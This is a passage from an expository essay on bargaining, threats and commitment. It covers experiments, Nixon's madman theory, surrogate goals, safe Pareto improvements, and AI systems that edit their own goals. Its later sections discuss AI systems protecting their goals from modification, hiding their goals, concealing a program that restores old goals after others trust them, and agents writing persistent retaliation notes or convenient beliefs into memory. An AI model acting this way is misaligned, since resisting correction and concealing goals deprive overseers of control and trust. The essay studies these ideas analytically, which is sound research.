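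No responder committed to 10 euros. In the two versions that allowed commitments, responders demanded about 6.45 euros on average, and the most common demand was 6, or half. Proposers in the ordinary ultimatum game, who had the same chance to take nearly everything, were greedier. Chlaß and Miettinen think responders held back because people return fair treatment and dislike having more choices than the other side.

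In another version, both players committed at the same time, as in a commitment race. The proposers had nothing to gain by committing, because they could have waited and adjusted their offer to the responder's demand. Many committed anyway, often to half of the 12 euros, so few of these commitments clashed. In later rounds, nearly all pairs reached an agreement in both versions that allowed commitments, while rejections remained common in the ordinary ultimatum game.

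This is encouraging, but the students were dividing a small sum of money with an obvious midpoint. Kokotajlo's two AI systems went to war because they disagreed about what split was fair, and nothing in the experiment created that kind of disagreement. The students could also see every commitment and knew the computer would enforce it.

People often choose commitments that are too weak to bind them. Chlaß and Miettinen describe a 2024 experiment by Chen and colleagues in which responders chose both a minimum demand and a penalty they would pay for accepting less. Proposers conceded more when the penalty was high enough to make the demand credible, but many responders set it so low that they would still have been better off accepting less and paying it.

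### Convincing oneself

Research on beliefs has looked more at optimism than at suspicion. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein, 1997) reviews experiments based on a real lawsuit over a collision between a car and a motorcycle. In each pair of participants, one played the plaintiff, who wanted $100,000, and the other played the defendant. They had 30 minutes to settle, and delay reduced what both sides earned. If they failed, the decision of a judge who had read the same documents determined the payment.

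Before negotiating, participants guessed the judge's award and could earn a bonus for accuracy. Plaintiffs guessed about $14,500 more than defendants on average, and pairs whose guesses were further apart were less likely to settle. To test whether the bias caused pairs to fail to settle, the researchers told some participants which side they were on before they read the documents, and others only afterwards. In the first group, 28 per cent of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6 per cent in the second.

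Both groups had read the same facts, but those who already knew their role seem to have interpreted them in their own favour. Two countries that each expect to win a war are in the same situation. The result also illustrates why an optimistic belief may fail as a bargaining tactic. Each side had become more stubborn, but its opponent was biased too and did not give way. Neither side had chosen its bias to influence the other, and the experiment did not show either side the other's bias.

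Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele (2019), in *Deception and Self-Deception*, studied whether people change their beliefs when they have something to gain by persuading others. Across two experiments, 688 people took a difficult test. Half then learned that they could earn money by convincing others, in a short conversation, that they had done well. Before the conversation, everyone privately stated how well they thought they had done. Those who expected to persuade someone were more overconfident than the rest, although they had nothing to gain by exaggerating in private.

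Schwardmann and van der Weele also gave participants partly random feedback on their performance. Those who became more confident through luck alone were more persuasive in the conversations. This supports Dai's suggestion that evolution gave people beliefs that are useful for others to see. It is also good evidence that a false belief can help its holder, because chance determined who received the extra confidence.

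But the participants didn't decide to become overconfident, and they may not have noticed the change. They were also trying to impress someone, not resist a threat. Someone who believes he did well on a test risks little by acting on that belief for a few minutes, but a defender that convinces itself it will win a war may have to fight that war.

### The madman theory in practice

President Richard Nixon tried to end the Vietnam War by seeming irrational, though he did not intend to become so. His chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, recalled Nixon saying he wanted North Vietnam to believe he might do anything to stop the war. His staff would let slip that nobody could restrain him when he was angry, and that he controlled nuclear weapons.

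In October 1969 the Nixon administration raised the readiness of American nuclear forces around the world. Eighteen B-52 bombers flew near the Soviet border for three days. The American public knew nothing about the alert, but Nixon expected the Soviet Union to notice it and press North Vietnam to make peace. The alert produced no settlement, and the United States did not sign a peace agreement until January 1973.

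Scott Sagan and Jeremi Suri argued in *The Madman Nuclear Alert* (2003) that the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev had not understood Nixon's message, and they thought the extra military activity had increased the risk of an accident. Historians do not all agree about the alert's purpose. The US State Department's published history mentions another possibility, that Nixon wanted to discourage a Soviet nuclear strike on China. No such strike took place, but it may never have been likely, so the alert is hard to count as either a clear failure or a success.

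The political scientists Samuel Seitz and Caitlin Talmadge concluded in *The Predictable Hazards of Unpredictability* (2020) that madman tactics usually fail, and gave three reasons. The target may not receive the message, as seems to have happened with Brezhnev. It may receive the message but not believe it. Or it may believe the leader is mad and still refuse to give way, because it cannot trust a mad leader to stop once he gets what he wants.

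The challenger's game makes the last reason more precise. A defender that retaliates half the time after an attack, but never strikes otherwise, deters the challenger, who would average −0.5 by attacking and 0 by staying out. If the defender is erratic and strikes half the time whatever the challenger does, attacking still averages −0.5 but staying out averages −2, so the challenger attacks. Attacking is the better choice against an erratic defender whenever the probability of a strike is below 1.

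Roseanne McManus found a similar pattern among real leaders. In *Crazy Like a Fox?* (2021), she used news reports to measure how mad other people thought each leader was, and compared this with the outcomes of the leader's disputes. Leaders with a reputation for madness were worse at deterring challenges. Once a crisis had begun, the reputation sometimes hurt them, though it could help under certain conditions.

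In *Revisiting the Madman Theory* (2019), McManus argued that someone who reasons clearly but cares to an extreme degree about one issue is in a better position than someone whose behaviour generally makes no sense, because opponents can tell what will satisfy the first person. This is much like the difference between the vengeful defender and the erratic one.

These comparisons do not prove that a reputation for madness causes failure. A leader may seem mad because he makes demands that nobody would accept even if he seemed sane. Leaders may also resort to madman tactics when they are already in a weak position. The research also does not test what happens when a leader deliberately makes himself mad, since news reports record only what others think of him.

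Experiments are somewhat more favourable to the strategy. Joshua Schwartz's *Madman or Mad Genius?* (2023) used five survey experiments and found that seeming mad gave a leader limited advantages against foreign opponents but reduced his support at home. The Program on Negotiation's *Emotion in Negotiations* describes experiments in which people conceded more to someone whose emotions kept changing than to someone who was consistently angry, because the changes made them feel less in control. It adds that nobody knows whether pretending to be unpredictable would work as well.

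Donald Trump has used the strategy openly. During trade talks with South Korea in 2017, he told American negotiators to warn that "this crazy guy" would pull out of the deal. In his 2024 election campaign, he presented his unpredictability as a way to deter China from attacking Taiwan. McManus argued that talking about the strategy makes it less effective, because it suggests that the madness is an act. In 2017, Jonathan Stevenson argued that Trump's approach had a further weakness. Nixon had tried to look as if events had pushed him too far and he would calm down if his opponents gave in, but Trump made extreme threats routinely, so North Korea had less reason to expect that giving in would end them.

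In *The Limits of Madman Theory* (January 2025), McManus notes that Nixon, Nikita Khrushchev, Saddam Hussein and Muammar Gaddafi all failed to win major disputes despite their reputations for madness. A list of such failures may leave out successes, because a frightened opponent may never start a dispute. But in statistical work, McManus found that leaders with such reputations faced more challenges.

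### Presidents raised in a culture of honour

Allan Dafoe and Devin Caughey (2016), in *Honor and War*, studied a disposition that leaders actually have rather than one they feign. About a third of American presidents grew up in the South, where researchers have long described a culture of honour. People in such a culture care a great deal about their reputation for standing firm and expect one another to answer insults with force. A president's birthplace has little to do with the international disputes that arise once he is in office, although presidents were not assigned to regions at random.

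Dafoe and Caughey compared disputes under southern presidents with those under other presidents. Disputes under southern presidents were twice as likely to involve the use of force, lasted twice as long on average, and were three times as likely to end in an American victory. Other differences between the two groups did not seem to explain the results.

This is some of the best evidence that a genuine concern for reputation can help a state get its way, and that it also leads to more violence. The southern presidents resemble Friedman and Singh's vengeful players, who do fight, more than the defender in the challenger's game, who never has to. But the number of presidents is small, and American military power may have made it easier to benefit from standing firm. Leaders of a weaker country with the same concern for reputation might have fought just as often and won less.

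The comparison also includes only disputes that had already begun, so it misses any opponents who stayed out because they feared the president's reaction. Winning more often does not necessarily mean that a president's concern for honour served the country's interests, because the harm done in winning a dispute can outweigh the gains.

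## Resisting threats without becoming hostile

Southern presidents won more of their disputes, but they also fought more. A hostile disposition protects an agent by reducing what others can expect to gain from pressuring it. Secrecy, careful delegation and partial refusal can do the same with less fighting. Other methods limit the damage when a threat fails, without changing what the threatener can expect to gain.

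### Keeping secrets and delegating

Wei Dai's house seller was in a weak position because buyers could find out what he owed. Suppose instead that they can't, but know that three-quarters of such sellers owe $250,000 and the rest owe $200,000. As before, buyers' valuations range evenly from $200,000 to $300,000. An offer of $250,000 always succeeds, while an offer of $200,000 succeeds a quarter of the time. The higher offer is better for the third of buyers who value the house above about $267,000. A seller who owes only $200,000 therefore gains about $17,000 on average from secrecy, without believing anything false. But secrecy helps him only if enough other sellers really do have high debts. If only half of them owed $250,000, no buyer would offer that much, and he would gain nothing.

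He could instead leave the sale to an estate agent who doesn't know about the debt and has orders to refuse anything below $250,000. If buyers know about the orders, he gains $25,000 on average, as much as the best false belief gave him. He still knows what he owes, so he won't sell his car for no reason. However, the agent must have no way to consult him, or a buyer could offer $240,000 and ask the agent to call him.

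Delegation can also defeat a threat. If only the bank could open the safe in Parfit's robbery, and the robber knew this, he would gain nothing by threatening the children. But if the robber didn't believe it, the father could no longer save them by giving in.

Secrecy is harder for an agent that has made itself unable to lie. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes an agent defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. Attackers leave a strong castle alone, destroy a weak one, and raid the surrounding fields if they are unsure which it is. An agent that cannot lie reveals a weak castle by staying silent, because it would have announced a strong one. If everyone knows that the agent can lie, attackers learn nothing from its announcements and always raid the fields. If the agent loses 10 when the castle is destroyed and 2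 when the fields are raided, it loses 5 on average if it cannot lie and 2 if it can.

An agent may also want to hide what it cares about, so that others don't know what to threaten. Miller and colleagues think this would be hard, because an agent's actions reveal its goals unless it acts at random.

### Refusing in proportion

Suppose a proposer suggests how to divide 100 units, and a responder either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Both consider 50 each fair. If the proposer tries to keep 70, the responder can accept with a probability just under 5/7, so the proposer averages just under 50 and gains nothing from the unfair demand. More generally, if the proposer tries to keep x units, where x is more than 50, the responder accepts with a probability just under 50/x.

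| Proposer tries to keep | Chance of acceptance (just under) | Responder's average | Average units lost to refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 83% | 33 | 17 |
| 70 | 71% | 21 | 29 |
| 80 | 62.5% | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| 90 | 56% | 6 | 44 |

A responder that refused every unfair demand would also discourage them, but it would get nothing whenever someone made one anyway. Refusing in proportion to how unfair the demand is preserves part of the deal, and less is lost over small disagreements than over large ones.

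Refusing is still a threat, because a responder that turns down 30 units loses them. The responder has to bind itself to the policy or follow it as an updateless agent would, and the proposer has to know about the policy before making a demand. The responder also needs to know what the proposer would get if it refused. If the proposer would still get 20 units, it could average about 56 by demanding 70 from a responder that accepts 5/7 of the time. To keep that average below 50, the responder would have to accept less than 60 per cent of the time.

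A refusal must also be final, or the proposer can gain by making an unfair demand first. Suppose a proposer demands 90 out of 100 and, if refused, offers an equal split. If the responder accepts the first offer just under 5/9 of the time and always accepts the second, the proposer averages about 72, more than the 50 it would get by offering an equal split at the start. But a responder that never reconsiders will also miss better offers made for honest reasons, such as new information.

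The method works best when both sides agree on what is fair. In the earlier example, A thinks it should get 67 of the 100 units, while B thinks each side should get 50. If A proposes its split, B accepts just under three-quarters of the time. If B proposes an equal split, A accepts just under two-thirds of the time, because it thinks B deserves only 33. Roughly a quarter to a third of their deals therefore fail, even though neither side is trying to exploit the other.

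### Giving threateners another target

A surrogate goal is an added goal meant to draw threats away from what an agent originally cares about. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016. Tobias Baumann published the first account of it in 2017 and coined the name.

In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann imagines that Alice wants money but cares more about staying alive, so Bob might threaten to kill her unless she pays him. She changes herself to care intensely about preventing anyone from making a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. Bob can now threaten to make the sphere instead. Alice may still pay, but if she refuses and Bob carries out his threat, she survives.

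Miller and colleagues describe a more ambitious version, in which an imaginary AI system wants only to maximize the number of paperclips. Expecting to meet hostile agents, it visibly changes itself so that it dreads green paperclips. Its enemies then make green paperclips to hurt it, which increases the total number of paperclips. Baumann had also considered surrogate goals whose violation would serve the original goals, but thought them especially fragile. One difficulty is that the changed system will work to prevent green paperclips, and may give up ordinary ones to do so.

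A made-up example shows why a threatener might accept the substitute. Suppose the threatener demands 20 units and, if refused, does damage worth 100 to the target at a cost of 5 to itself. The target gives in 80 per cent of the time. It loses 36 on average, 16 in payments and 20 in damage, while the threatener gains 15. Now suppose the target adopts a surrogate goal that the threatener can attack at a cost of 4, and gives in just as often. The target now loses only the 16 in payments, measured by its original payoffs. The threatener gains 15.2, so it prefers to threaten the surrogate goal.

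The target has to take the new threat as seriously as the old one. If it gave in to the new threat only 70 per cent of the time, the threatener would gain 12.8 and go back to the original threat. The Center on Long-Term Risk points out that an agent could adopt a policy of giving in to both threats equally often, without acquiring a new goal.

A surrogate goal can invite more threats if it is too easy to attack. Suppose the threatener would lose 90 by carrying out the original threat, perhaps because murder is severely punished. It would lose 2 on average by making that threat, so it would leave the target alone. But if the target had a surrogate goal of preventing platinum spheres, and the threatener would lose only 4 by making one, it would threaten to do so, and the target would lose 16 instead of nothing.

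Baumann recommends a surrogate goal that is about as attractive to threaten as the original. This is hard to arrange because threateners differ in what they can do and may know things about their own costs that the target doesn't. Conditions may also change, such as the price of platinum if the surrogate goal involves platinum. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* suggests making the surrogate clearly more attractive to threaten, but this weakens the target's bargaining position.

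It is also difficult to make a surrogate goal credible, because people judge what others care about partly by what they do, and a good surrogate goal doesn't affect ordinary behaviour. Alice could prove her sincerity by spending money on preventing platinum spheres, but that would waste it. Once she has changed, she also has a reason to hide her new goal so that nobody threatens it, so Baumann suggests that she announce the change beforehand. If Bob still doesn't believe her, he threatens her life as he would have done anyway, and she responds as before. Failing to convince others is therefore less dangerous with a surrogate goal than with vengefulness.

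Alice must also keep the new goal. Since the sphere now matters to her, she may want to protect it with another surrogate goal, or stop caring about it so that nobody can threaten it. Like the vengeful defender, she needs some way to prevent further edits. An updateless agent would not need one, because it could respond to threats against the sphere as a matter of policy.

### Making conflict cheaper without encouraging it

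Surrogate goals are one example of a safe Pareto improvement, the kind of change that DiGiovanni's agenda aims to promote. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2022), define it for players who delegate their decisions to representatives. Let Π(G) be the outcome the representatives reach when told to play game G. A modified game G′ is a safe Pareto improvement on G if

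u_i(Π(G′)) ≥ u_i(Π(G)) for every player i, with certainty

where u_i is player i's original payoff. The players don't need to predict either outcome. They need only assume that representatives never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the opponent does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way.

In Oesterheld and Conitzer's example, two countries discover oil in the desert between them. Each appoints a commission to decide whether to demand the desert and whether to send an army. By default, both raise armies, and if both demand the desert, they go to war. The countries could instead tell their commissions to raise no army, but to dislike a clash of unarmed demands as much as war. The commissions then face the same choices as before, so they should make the same demands, but a clash is now harmless. Each country must give this instruction only on the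 condition that the other does too, because otherwise the other could send an army against an unarmed neighbour.

The division game shows why representatives must still be instructed to treat a clash as bad. In that game, letting each side keep 10 after a clash encouraged stubbornness and left both worse off. Suppose the agents represent two principals, who arrange for each side to keep 10 after a clash but tell their representatives to act as if their side would get nothing.

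| What happens after a clash | Chance of a clash | Average payoff for each side |
|---|---|---|
| Each side gets nothing | 36% | 32 |
| Each side gets 10, and representatives value it at 10 | 56% | 27.5 |
| Each side gets 10, but representatives value it at 0 | 36% | 35.6 |

The last arrangement is safe however often the representatives are stubborn, because they behave as they would have before and each clash does less damage.

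Sometimes one side can make such a change alone. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe two robots that must choose a project and share a resource. One robot is tempted to steal the resource, so the other wastes effort guarding it. If the first robot's owner commits it not to steal, the other no longer needs to guard the resource. But the commitment could also change which project the robots choose, so the owner has to adjust the robot's goals to keep the bargaining over projects the same.

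### Promises that others can check afterwards

It may be hard to prove that a representative really treats a payoff of 10 as 0, especially if the representative is a person. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) looks for safe Pareto improvements that rely only on promises others can check by watching what happens.

In the main example, melting ice opens a sea route between two countries. Each can claim the disputed part by diplomatic announcement or by sending its navy. Before acting, they play a "token game", in which each secretly writes down one of these choices and they reveal them together. The written choices have no effect in themselves, but the countries have promised to act in a particular way for each combination.

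| Choices | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs in the token game |
|---|---|---|
| Both announce | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
| One sends its navy, the other announces | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| Both send their navies | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

Each token payoff is 2 more than 0.6 times the original. Since this keeps every comparison between gambles the same, the countries have no reason to choose differently. Sauerberg and Oesterheld print −5.5 for the last outcome, but their formula gives −4.

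The countries produce these payoffs by using options they would normally avoid. If both claimed the whole route, one by navy and the other by announcement, they would get 8 and −1. Neither would normally do this, because a country always does better by claiming only the disputed part. But if the token game ends with one navy and one announcement, they can give the side with the navy 8 with probability two-thirds and −1 otherwise. That side then averages 5 and the other averages 2. If both write down their navies, a fair coin decides between shared control and war, so war is still possible but half as likely.

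An observer can check whether the countries followed the public coin toss and did what they promised, without knowing what their leaders wanted. The countries can also play the token game themselves, without representatives.

A token game cannot improve the division game, because every outcome except a clash already uses all 100 units. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) get around this by involving an outsider. A and B write down whether they are stubborn or flexible and promise never to waste the units. If both write "stubborn", they give all 100 to the outsider. Otherwise they divide the units as usual. Beforehand, they sell the outsider the right to this payment and split the price equally.

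An outsider who expects a clash 36 per cent of the time would pay up to 36 units. If the outsider pays 36, A and B receive 18 each, and their average payoff rises from 32 to 50. They have no new reason to be stubborn, because they get the 18 whatever they write and still get nothing more after a clash. But the outsider must have no influence over their choices, and A and B must not learn the price until they have chosen, because it could change what they expect of each other.

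### Programs that renegotiate

Agents that can read each other's code can build an improvement into their programs. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, describe a renegotiation program that works as follows:

1. It checks whether the other program can also renegotiate. If not, it follows its default strategy.
2. If both can, it works out what would happen if both followed their defaults.
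3. If that outcome is wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement, they carry it out. Otherwise they follow their defaults.

In one example, two assistants must agree on a meeting time. The first slot is worth 3 to one assistant and 1 to the other, and the second reverses these values. A third slot is worth 1 to each, and no meeting is worth 0. If each assistant insists on its favourite slot, the meeting doesn't happen. Two renegotiation programs could settle on the third slot instead.

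They might still disagree about which improvement to make. In a more elaborate version, each program specifies a set of acceptable improvements, and the programs select from those in both sets. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about what the players believe, each player always has a best choice of program that helps guarantee a minimum payoff for both. A player's minimum is its lowest payoff in any efficient outcome, meaning one where nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. In the meeting example, this minimum is 1 for each side.

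If the only efficient splits in the division game are 80–20, 50–50 and 20–80, the minimum is 20. After a clash, each program would take 20 instead of nothing. But if one side could also take all 100, the minimum would be 0. The programs would then prevent only losses worse than getting no units, such as damage from a war.

The minimum is low enough that a stubborn opponent gets no more from renegotiating than it would have got by giving in completely, so an agent can offer that minimum without rewarding the opponent for holding out. The proof assumes that players are certain others won't punish them for being willing to renegotiate.

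### Why agents might not adopt these improvements

In its 2026 agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk lists three reasons why an agent might refuse an improvement that would benefit everyone. The agent may fear that others who accept the improvement will then bargain harder, or that those who refuse it will bargain harder. The parties may also insist on different improvements, which brings back the original bargaining problem.

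The fear of harder bargaining is reasonable in the division game. If a clash leaves each side with 20, a stubborn agent never does worse than a flexible one and does better against a flexible opponent. If both agents choose their demands with this in mind, both become stubborn and get 20 each, less than the 32 they averaged without the safeguard. If they stay stubborn 60 per cent of the time, as before, the safeguard raises their average to 39.2.

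The Center considers two rules that might keep demands from rising. Under "participation independence", an agent makes the same demands whether or not its opponent joins the scheme. Under "foreknowledge independence", it makes the demands it would have made if it had known beforehand that its opponent wouldn't join. An agent might demand 60 from everyone because it expects the scheme to protect it. That agent follows the first rule, but it breaks the second if it would have demanded only 50 from an opponent it knew wouldn't join. In the division game, only the second rule prevents the drift to 20 each. The Center regards it as an open question which rule agents would need.

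Surrogate goals may work only if an agent adopts them before making its other commitments. An agent that chooses its demands after adopting a surrogate goal has something to lose if threateners target that goal, so it has a reason to keep its demands moderate. But agents may commit to crude demands before they have heard of safe Pareto improvements.

The players may also have more than one improvement to choose from. Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random games for each size from three to nine options per player. Token games with payments between the players made improvements possible much more often than earlier methods did. But payments tended to make it harder to agree on which improvement to adopt, since they allow one side to gain at the other's expense.

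### Waiting before a commitment binds

Agents could also agree that no commitment will bind until a fixed period has passed. Suppose A and B each declare that they will be stubborn before seeing the other's declaration, then discover the clash during the waiting period. The one that declared later can withdraw and take 20 instead of nothing. If each is equally likely to declare first, each averages 50.

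This delay can start a new race. Each side wants to declare first and would rush to end its own waiting period early if it could. Each might also announce that it will never withdraw, hoping to frighten the other into withdrawing. The rules could forbid shortening the period, keep final decisions sealed until it ends, and let only the later side make its decision depend on the other's. These rules would remove the later races but not the first one. If A is always faster, B gets 20 every time, which is less than the 32 it averaged before. The two sides are therefore more likely to agree to a delay before they know which will be faster.

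The Center on Long-Term Risk raises a related objection to revocable commitments. If others know that an agent will withdraw its commitment when demands clash, they can exploit this by demanding more. The agent may then prefer a commitment it cannot withdraw, which it could make outside the agreed system by editing itself to be permanently stubborn. A delay therefore works only if agents cannot make such edits or others ignore them.

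### Which methods an agent can use alone

| Method | What others must see | What the parties must agree on | If only one side adopts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Nothing about the secret itself | Nothing | It can work if enough others are in a strong position |
| A delegate who cannot give in | The delegate's limits | Nothing | It can work, but some good deals fail |
| Proportional refusal | The policy, before they make a demand | Roughly what is fair | It can work, but disagreements about fairness waste deals |
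| Surrogate goal | That the agent will take the new threat seriously | Nothing, but threateners must prefer the new target | It can work, and if nobody believes it, threats continue as before |
| New instructions to representatives | The instructions, and that representatives follow them | Which improvement to use | Usually nothing changes, though some improvements need only one side |
| Token game | Whether each side keeps its promise | The game and what each result means | The parties play the original game |
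| Renegotiation programs | Each other's code | At least one improvement | Both follow their defaults |
| Delayed commitments | When each side committed, and to what | The rules and a shared record | The side that waits may face one that is already bound |

An agent facing an uncooperative opponent can use only methods that don't need the opponent's cooperation. Of these, proportional refusal is closest to a hostile disposition, since it relies on being willing to accept a loss to deny the other side a gain. A threatener might punish an agent for adopting it. Baumann therefore suggests adopting a surrogate goal before any policy of resisting threats, so that the punishment falls on the surrogate. But the agent must not refuse more often because refusing now harms it less, or threateners will target its original goals again.

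## AI systems that can alter their own goals and beliefs

A surrogate goal and a taste for revenge both require an agent to change what it wants. According to a standard argument about AI, capable systems would usually refuse to do this. Suppose a system that wants to make as many paperclips as possible considers switching to thumbtacks. It would judge the switch by its current goal and reject it because it would lead to fewer paperclips. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, concluded that almost all systems would therefore protect their goals from modification.

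Omohundro allowed a few exceptions. A system might have preferences about the form of its own goals, or change them to save the memory they take up. It might also add "a term which encourages revenge even if it is costly" and reveal this to an opponent, who may then decide not to attack. The defender does this in the challenger's game, and he noted that it works only if the opponent believes the change is real.

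### When an agent leaves its goals alone

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, by Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), shows when the argument for protecting goals holds. In their model, an agent chooses at each step what to do in the world and which goals it will have at the next step. Its choices depend on how it values the future, and they compared three kinds of agent that differ in this respect.

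A "realistic" agent judges the future by its present goals and correctly predicts what it will do after an edit. It values each choice at

E[u + γV]

where E means the expected value, u is how good the next outcome is by its present goals, V is the value, also by its present goals, of everything its edited self will go on to do, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later outcomes less weight. An "ignorant" agent also uses its present goals but assumes it will go on choosing as it does now. A "hedonistic" agent judges each future moment by whatever goals it will have by then.

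Everitt and colleagues give the example of a chess program that finds a bug allowing it to rewrite its own goals. A hedonistic version makes itself fully satisfied with every outcome and has no further reason to play well. An ignorant version assumes the edit makes no difference, so it might damage itself by accident. A realistic version predicts that a fully satisfied program would play badly, so it leaves its goals alone. Everitt and colleagues proved that a realistic agent makes only harmless edits. An earlier proof in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) assumed that an agent edits itself only if it expects a definite improvement, but the new proof does not need that assumption.

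However, the proof assumes that what the agent observes next does not depend on its edits. Everitt and colleagues called this mainly a technical assumption, but it rules out Omohundro's exception. If a challenger inspects the defender's goals before deciding whether to attack, what the defender observes next depends on its edits.

Without the assumption, any of the three agents might become vengeful. Suppose again that challengers notice a taste for revenge with probability q, and that they stay out if they notice it and attack if they don't. The defender gets 2 if it stays unmodified.

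| Agent | Value it puts on becoming vengeful | When it makes the change |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 5q | If q is above 0.4 |
| Ignorant | 5q + 2(1 − q) | If q is above 0 |
| Hedonistic | 5q + 3(1 − q) | Always |

The realistic agent changes its goals only when the change benefits it as measured by its original payoffs. The ignorant agent expects to yield if deterrence fails, so it overlooks the damage its revenge would do. The hedonistic agent counts the satisfaction of revenge as a gain, so it would become vengeful even if nobody could see the change. The same reasoning can therefore lead an agent to protect its goals or to adopt a taste for revenge, depending on how others respond.

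### The case for frequent changes

Miller and colleagues argue that exceptions like Omohundro's would be common among AI systems that have to deal with others of similar power. They expect a system to change its goals when three conditions hold:

- It expects to do better by its old goals if it changes them.
- It cares how other agents will treat it.
- Others can at least partly observe its goals.

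Miller and colleagues argue that the first condition can be met because others may respond to a system's goals themselves. If only its behaviour mattered, the system could act as the new goals would lead it to act and still keep its old ones. Their example is a villain with a brain scanner who will destroy everything the system values unless it changes what it wants.

The other two conditions make sense in the challenger's game. A defender gains nothing from becoming vengeful if it is already too strong to attack, and it has no reason to change its goals if nobody can see them. But the conditions don't cover whether the change will last. They also matter less to an updateless agent, which can retaliate as a matter of policy without changing its goals. Miller and colleagues set aside the question of which decision rule an advanced system would follow.

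They also think a system's reputation would matter less if it could edit itself. After breaking a promise, it could edit itself to win back trust, so it would lose less by breaking its word, and others would have less reason to rely on its record. This assumes that others would believe the later edit, but a partner who has just seen the system break its word might expect it to reverse that edit too.

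If everyone knows that a system could make itself honest, they may take its refusal to do so as a sign of dishonesty. But as with refusing an inspection, the inference is weaker if the system has another reason to refuse, such as a developer's ban on all edits.

### Resisting blackmail

A system could make itself strongly averse to giving in to blackmail, so that blackmailers leave it alone. In an earlier example, a threatener demanded 20 units and, if refused, did damage worth 100 to the target at a cost of 5 to itself. A threatener who knows that the target will never pay expects to lose 5, so it makes no threat. But some threateners may have committed themselves to the threat before they learned this. If they make up more than a fifth of all threateners, the target loses more on average by never paying than by always paying.

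The system also has to decide what counts as blackmail. Miller and colleagues compare an opponent who refuses to accept less than $80 out of $100 with one who asks for $50, and with a barista who won't hand over a latte for less than $3.95. A system that misjudged this would refuse ordinary trades, or fight an opponent who thought their demand was fair.

They also consider Pascal's mugging, in which someone threatens a harm so vast that even a one-in-a-trillion chance of it seems worth paying to avoid. They suggest that a system could stop caring about unlikely harms that others use as threats. But paying looked like the better choice under the system's original goals, so by those goals the edit helps only if it discourages people from making the threat.

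### How sensible changes can reverse a goal

Miller and colleagues describe a paperclip maximiser that forms an alliance with a thumbtack maximiser. To build trust, each changes its goals to give equal weight to both products. They then unexpectedly meet a powerful third system whose goals favour thumbtacks and oppose paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt those goals. They agree, so the original paperclip maximiser now aims to get rid of paperclips, although it accepted each change voluntarily.

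Some made-up numbers show how this could happen.

| Outcome | Paperclips | Thumbtacks | Value by the shared goal (average of the two) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alliance | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Alliance | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| War with the third system | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Adopting the third system's goals | 0 | 300 | 150 |

The paperclip maximiser joins the alliance because 120 paperclips are better than 100. When it meets the third system, it judges by the shared goal and prefers 150 to 40. By its original goal, it should have fought, because fighting would have produced 40 paperclips instead of none.

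A realistic agent would consider this danger before its first change. Suppose the paperclip maximiser would keep 40 paperclips in a war whether or not it had an ally. Joining the alliance without a safeguard would then be worthwhile only if the chance of meeting the third system were below one in three. The chain of changes therefore depends on the system overlooking or underestimating that chance.

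As a safeguard, Miller and colleagues suggest that the system accept a later change only if the change is an improvement by every set of goals the system has had. This rule would also help the vengeful defender and the spiteful fishing party. The defender would keep its motive after an attack because dropping it would be worse by its new goals. The fishing party would stop at a weight of −1 because further spite would be worse by its original goals.

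The same rule makes mistakes permanent. If a defender discovers that nobody can see its new motive, dropping that motive would serve its original payoffs better, but the defender would refuse because it now judges the change by its new goals.

The original system might also hide a program that restores its old goals later, after others have come to trust the new ones. This would undo the changed system's new goals, so Miller and colleagues expect it to spend resources searching for such a program. Other systems would also suspect that one exists, and so would be less willing to reward the change.

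### Whether competition would make goals alike

Miller and colleagues also predict that extreme competition might leave AI systems with nearly the same goals. They assume that many systems with the same technology compete for resources they need to survive, that falling slightly behind is fatal, and that the systems do not agree to limit the competition. If one system gains resources by giving more weight to influencing others, for example by caring more about keeping its word to allies, its rivals have to do the same. Eventually all the systems give almost no weight to anything else.

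To illustrate this, one of the researchers tells students a story about a starving city. Lord Voldemort offers to free 70 per cent of its people from the need to eat, choosing those who have injured themselves the most. Nearly everyone then accepts death or stops just short of it.

The argument works only if every small increase in weight brings more resources, which may not be true. In the challenger's game, any visible taste for revenge worth more than 2 deters an attack, so a much stronger one adds no deterrence. Similarly, a system that already cares enough to keep every promise it might make gains nothing by caring more, unless others can recognise a stronger motive more easily.

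Miller and colleagues describe convergence as possible but give several reasons it might not happen. Different environments could favour different goals, and aggressive systems could coexist with passive ones, as bullies did with unmodified players in the contest where players either fight or give way. Systems with similar goals might also find it easier to cooperate, which would limit the competition that had made them similar.

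### What AI systems can change today

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers set during training, and on the text it reads while working. An AI agent built on such a model can already change some of that text. *Agents of Chaos*, a study carried out in February 2026, examines OpenClaw, open-source software that connects language models to lasting memory, scheduling and tools. Such agents can have access to files and run commands, so one could write itself a note to retaliate against anyone who cheats it and read the note in later sessions.

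An AI agent could change its beliefs in the same way, for example by recording that 30 per cent of its contacts will attack. The suspicious defender had to forget or ignore its reason for adopting its belief. An agent could forget the reason by saving only the claim, though it might still find evidence against the claim elsewhere in its records.

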